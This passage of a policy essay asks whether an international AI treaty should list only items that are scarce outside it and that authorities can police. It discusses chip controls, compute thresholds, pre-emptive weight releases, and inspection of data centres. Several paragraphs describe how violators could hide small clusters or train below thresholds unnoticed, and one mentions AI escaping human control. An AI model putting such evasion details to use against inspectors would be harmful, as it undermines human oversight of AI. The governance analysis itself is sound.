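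Separate copies of a finished model don't have to communicate, so a company could rent chips below the threshold from ten unconnected data centres and serve customers from all of them. Training one model across ten distant sites would be very difficult.

### Making models, using them and releasing them

Chip controls probably slow Chinese developers. Graylin thinks the controls measurably hinder them, though he expects diminishing returns from tightening the controls. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, a small gap given how much more computing power American companies have. The gap is weak evidence of what a strict control would do, because Chinese developers have had smuggled and rented Nvidia chips throughout.

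The controls may matter more for widespread use of AI, which needs far more chips. Graylin thinks Huawei's large systems speed up training much more than they lower the cost of running models, so a chip shortage could limit how widely China's companies and armed forces use AI, even if Chinese models are nearly as good as American ones.

A model that is already public needs no more training, and running one copy takes few chips. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights fit on about 22 H200s, so a Chinese company could run 34 copies on rented chips without reaching the threshold in the November rule. The company could also use Ascend chips, or Nvidia chips it bought years ago. The rule doesn't restrict a criminal group based in a country outside the embargo list. Sastry and colleagues warned that it would be extremely difficult to find out which computers were running a given copy.

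## Whether an AI treaty should use these tests

Wassenaar, the American rules and China's catalogue mainly govern what crosses a border. Several treaty proposals of 2025 and 2026 would also limit what members may build at home. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote the most detailed one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They fear that AI far smarter than people would cause human extinction. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large training runs, gathers AI chips into monitored data centres and restricts some research.

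Foreign availability is a weaker objection to a treaty like this than to an entry on the Wassenaar control list, because more of the suppliers would belong to the treaty and members would promise to do more than refrain from exporting.

### Suppliers inside the treaty

A suppliers' club normally leaves out the countries it is worried about. China is outside Wassenaar, and Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models, so almost any Wassenaar entry for model weights would do badly on the foreign availability test. If China joined a treaty, its companies would have to obey the same limits as other members' companies.

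Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, they think the next developer would probably need a couple of years. The second figure is close to a guess, but it seems right that removing the two leading suppliers would cause a much longer delay than removing one.

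Getting countries to join is the hard part. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will doesn't exist yet. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

Some countries would probably stay outside even a successful treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that NATO's members and China sign but a few weaker AI developers do not. Finke thinks a signatory might have legal grounds to leave if an outsider gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. He recommends four months' notice for withdrawal because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took four months. Foreign availability could therefore affect how long members stay in a treaty as well as which items they control.

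### Duties on conduct

Chemists had published ways of making mustard gas decades before armies used it in the First World War. If a treaty listed only chemicals that a hostile government could not get for itself, mustard gas would not qualify. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists it anyway, in the strictest of its three schedules. Members promise not to make, keep or use chemical weapons, and they can honor that promise no matter how many people know how to make them.

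The guidelines for adding a chemical to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules are in the *Annex on Chemicals* from the OPCW, which runs the convention. None of them depends on whether non-members can supply the chemical or whether inspectors can track it. Commercial production does affect which schedule a chemical goes on. One guideline for Schedule 2 is that companies don't make the chemical in large quantities for permitted purposes, while chemicals on Schedule 3 may be made in bulk. Phosgene, a war gas that industry also uses to make plastics, is on Schedule 3.

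Companies must declare certain activities with scheduled chemicals, and governments control transfers of them, but the schedules don't define what a chemical weapon is. Under the American rules in 15 C.F.R. Part 710, any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity consistent with that purpose. Chlorine isn't on any schedule, but a member state that fills shells with it violates the treaty.

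An AI treaty could work the same way. A member could promise not to train models above a certain size, and the promise would still matter even if such models were free to download elsewhere.

Rules on conduct would be harder to check for AI than for chemical weapons. A chemical attack leaves casualties and residues, while someone running a downloaded model looks much like someone running any other program. Such rules answer the objection that the technology is already available abroad, but controllability matters as much as before. Armies also had other weapons to use instead of gas, and it is much less clear what a government would use instead of advanced AI.

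### The case for keeping the tests

The simplest argument for the tests is that inspectors have limited time. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors who could make 1,000 visits a year could visit each of the larger sites roughly once a year or more. If they had to visit every site above 0.1 megawatts equally often, they would reach each one, including the largest, only once every 10 to 30 years. This argument holds only if work on entries that fail the tests takes staff away from useful ones, so it doesn't apply to an entry that takes almost no staff time.

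Futile entries might also damage the credibility of the rest of the treaty. Finke assumes that signatories can't switch off one another's AI chips, so they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. If members constantly broke one entry and nobody minded, breaking another might harm their reputations less. This is plausible but not certain, since most drivers sometimes speed without deciding to ignore other laws.

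Controls would also burden everyone else. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that nuclear non-proliferation has needed inspections, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was at least somewhat enforceable because nuclear weapons need enriched uranium. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner asks what would have happened if bombs had needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would have started by monitoring enrichment plants and ended up monitoring anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks indefinite controls on AI models would expand in the same way.

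*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. These arguments depend on the cost of building a dangerous model continuing to fall, and would be much weaker if a treaty could slow that fall.

According to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, and restricting American releases would push more users towards them. This common objection is a good argument against an American rule or a treaty without China, but a poor one against a treaty that binds both countries.

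### The case for listing available things anyway

A control that will fail in six months can still work until then. Whether that justifies a listing depends on whether members apply the control before the capability spreads and whether somebody makes good use of the delay.

A listing can also require reports instead of imposing a ban. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members would report any training run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts, and hand inspectors the training code and data. The reports would be useful even if a company outside the treaty could do the same training, because inspectors would learn what developers can now achieve at that scale. But this would work only if developers reported honestly and inspectors understood the reports quickly enough to act on them.

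The argument from norms is weaker for AI than for chemical weapons. Engineers and investors may avoid work that most governments have condemned, even after the technology becomes easy to get, but only if they agree with the condemnation. Nerve gas disgusts nearly everyone, while many programmers think that publishing a model's weights is a public service.

Members could keep both tests and use them to decide which duty applies to an item, as well as whether to list it. The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules use commercial production in roughly this way. Members might ban transfers of items that few people have and require reports on items that many people have. Controllability should count for more when the duty is a ban, because a member that secretly breaks a ban gains an advantage over those that obey it, while a missing report usually does them less harm.

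### Publishing first to block a listing

If members can reject a listing because the item is already available, somebody can defeat the listing by releasing the item. Suppose a government proposes in March to list models that can find new flaws in the software that runs power stations. Members circulate the proposal and plan to vote in December, as they do at Wassenaar. A company with such a model has nine months to publish the weights. If it does, anyone can download them by December, and any member that dislikes the proposal can say the listing is pointless.

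Wassenaar's foreign availability criterion counts only supplies from outside its member states, so read literally it would ignore a model released by a company in one of them. Members could then list the model, but only after copies had spread. If the company were in a country outside the treaty, copies would still have spread, and the release would also count against listing the model.

A developer that publishes its models anyway gives up little by using this tactic. A government whose companies are behind might also welcome a release that removed the leaders' advantage. A company could also block a listing without meaning to. Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* notes that leading AI companies can alter global security faster than governments can design rules.

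Members could judge a model's availability as of the day someone proposes listing it. A later release then wouldn't count in the vote, and members could still set duties on how people modify or use the model, though the rule wouldn't stop the weights from spreading.

A better answer is to regulate publication itself. Members could forbid developers to publish any model above a certain size until testers had examined it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement with several tiers of openness, in which developers may publish weights only after showing that doing so is sufficiently safe. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), by contrast, argues that restricting access to weights may undermine safety, and proposes international oversight modelled on the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, instead.

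A rule on publishing would bind only members. If a developer were outside the treaty, members could negotiate with its government. American law already requires a President who keeps a control despite foreign availability to negotiate with the supplier's government. Members would have some leverage because, under the draft by Scher and colleagues, they would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members and could also refuse to rent chips to them.

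### Using the delay to prepare

Toner argued in 2025 that the time before a capability spreads is mainly valuable for preparing defences. She calls this period an "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can see what attackers will soon be able to do, and ends when the attackers can do it.

Toner's argument depends on the distinction between following the world's best models and keeping one particular ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, from terrorists. A government can follow the best models by watching the few companies that can afford to train them, and the cost of training the best model keeps rising. Keeping a particular ability from terrorists is much harder because copying it gets cheaper. Toner says an ability that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming computer only a couple of years later.

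For cyberattacks, she suggests using the buffer to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build the best models into defensive software and plan for recovery. For biology, her examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing broader vaccines and stockpiling protective equipment. She presents these as sketches, since she is not an expert in either field.

Toner does support limited delays, including keeping the newest models private for a while. She also wants better forecasts, which lengthen the buffer by letting defenders start earlier. If testers can see an ability coming three months before it appears, and open-weight models take six months to match it, defenders have nine months to prepare.

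This works only if defenders finish in time and their defences are good enough. Scher and colleagues doubt both. They think some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, may permanently favour the attacker. Even where defenders eventually win, as they might in computer security, attackers could have the advantage for a while. Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short, and that a new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking.

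Toner's plan seems most promising for software flaws, because a company can distribute a repair as quickly as someone else can distribute a model. Vaccines need trials and factories, so a few months would make little difference.

Toner and Scher's group disagree less than it first appears. Toner is discussing people who misuse AI, and says she is much less confident that adaptation would protect anyone from AI systems that escape human control. Scher's group worries most about that danger, and their treaty is mainly meant to stop anyone from building more capable models. The fact that anyone can download an older model is a weak argument against stopping the development of more capable ones.

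### How many months a listing could buy

Let L be the availability lag in months, and A the number of months between a capability's first appearance and the day authorities start applying a listing. The control is then useful for

M = max(0, L − A)

months. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Time to adopt and apply (A) | L = 3 | L = 6 | L = 12 | L = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 | 5 | 11 | 23 |
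| 4 months | 0 | 2 | 8 | 20 |
| 12 months | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 22 months | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The measured lag of about two to eight months is closest to the first two columns. Four months is roughly the 120 days that Scher and colleagues would give members to register their chips and move them to declared sites. Twenty-two months is about how long a Wassenaar change can take to reach EU law. At that speed, a listing of today's models would take effect well after people could download equivalent ones.

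The timing of reviews matters a great deal. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, describe one proposal in which members would review a compute threshold at least once a year, while other researchers want revisions as often as every couple of months. Suppose the lag is six months, members need one month to apply a decision, and a capability is equally likely to appear at any time between reviews. With yearly reviews, the control does some good only if the next review is less than five months away. Averaging over all the possible waiting times w gives

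(1/12) × ∫₀⁵ (5 − w) dw ≈ 1 month

of useful control. With a review every two months, the average wait is one month and the control is useful for four.

Scher and colleagues would let the head of the treaty's technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. This would make A very short, as long as both governments approved the change.

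Members can avoid the subtraction by listing a category before anyone has built anything in it. If they ban training runs above a certain size, the rule already applies when a new capability would otherwise have appeared, so A is zero. They can also raise L by bringing in more suppliers. The two-year estimate for a treaty that includes the United States and China falls in the last column, where even a 12-month procedure leaves a year of useful control.

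The formula leaves out any effect the listing has on the lag. It also treats each month as equally valuable, which is wrong if defenders need five months to finish a repair and the control gives them only four.

### What a treaty could list

These ratings are for a treaty that includes the United States, China and the main chip-producing countries.

| What members list | Scarce outside the treaty? | Can authorities police it? |
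|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Yes, for large numbers of new chips | Good for large sites, poor for small ones |
| Large training runs | Yes, while the threshold is high | Good at a high threshold, poor at a low one |
| Unreleased weights | Only until an outsider publishes a comparable model | Medium, since few people hold them but copying is easy |
| Named capabilities | Only for a short time | Poor |
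| Conduct | Depends on who stays outside | Good for publishing, poor for private research |

Chips do best on these tests overall, because few companies can make them and nobody can copy them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them. They expect further work to trace many of the rest, which would still leave around a million unaccounted for.

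The smaller a data centre is, the harder it is to find. One with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. With 1,000, the coolers look like those on a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred H100s fit into a 12-metre container. Sites of any size are harder to find when someone deliberately hides them, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with the computing power of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

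Training runs are easy to define, but the proposals disagree widely about how large a run to ban. Four drafts that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit runs above 10^24, 10^25, 10^27 and 10^27 FLOP, although the two with the highest limits would also require licences above 10^25. A low limit catches more models and is much harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10^24. At the same speed per chip, larger clusters would take:

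| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years |

A violator with 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building could therefore exceed the lower limit in less than two weeks, but could not realistically reach the higher one. Even Grok 4, trained with an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations, would have fallen below the higher limit.

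Scher and colleagues try to solve this by requiring members to declare every cluster larger than 16 H100s, so the hidden building would be illegal whatever its owner was training. Inspectors would still have to find it. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, the rate Scher's group uses, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today will need about 1,100 in two years.

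Some tools for checking how owners use their chips aren't usable yet. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), these include metering built into the chip and cryptographic proof of what a developer has trained. Until these tools are ready, a treaty would have to rely more on inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use.

Listing unreleased weights makes sense if the worry is theft or sale, but a rule that covers only transfers would not stop a company from using a dangerous model internally. Lawfare has criticised American reviews of new models on similar grounds, arguing that some of the most serious future risks might come from use inside companies.

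A list of named capabilities would most closely match what people fear. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Testing the model after training helps only partly. Scholefield and colleagues describe an argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer questions about biology without being able to help a beginner make a weapon.

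A moving limit on general ability would avoid some of the problems of a fixed one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on how smart superintelligence may get, with safeguards in place before each increase. The companies would still have to agree on how to measure general ability.

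Some conduct, such as publishing weights, is easy to detect because the developer wants people to find the weights. Research is much harder to detect. *Article VIII* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty would restrict research into more efficient ways of building leading models, training spread across many locations, training on consumer hardware, and kinds of AI beyond machine learning. Scher and colleagues think interviews and whistleblowers could help enforce such restrictions, because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But two researchers can work on a new idea without a large facility that inspectors could find. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that studies of how to verify such limits could also help people evade them.

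None of these listings deals fully with weights that are already public. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above the 10^24 FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose, many of them open-weight. They accept that no treaty could stop people from using those models, and would ban further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. Anyone could own 16 H100s without monitoring, and those chips would take about 73 days to reach that limit. Their owner could therefore make fairly large changes to a downloaded model without breaking the rule, and could probably break it unnoticed.

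Scher and colleagues were less worried about existing models because, in August 2025, it wasn't obvious that running them could do much to advance superintelligence. They warned that if developers trained a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments would have to control its use as well. The open-weight models of 2026 are much more capable. The longer governments wait to agree on a treaty, the more of the danger will come from models that people have already downloaded.
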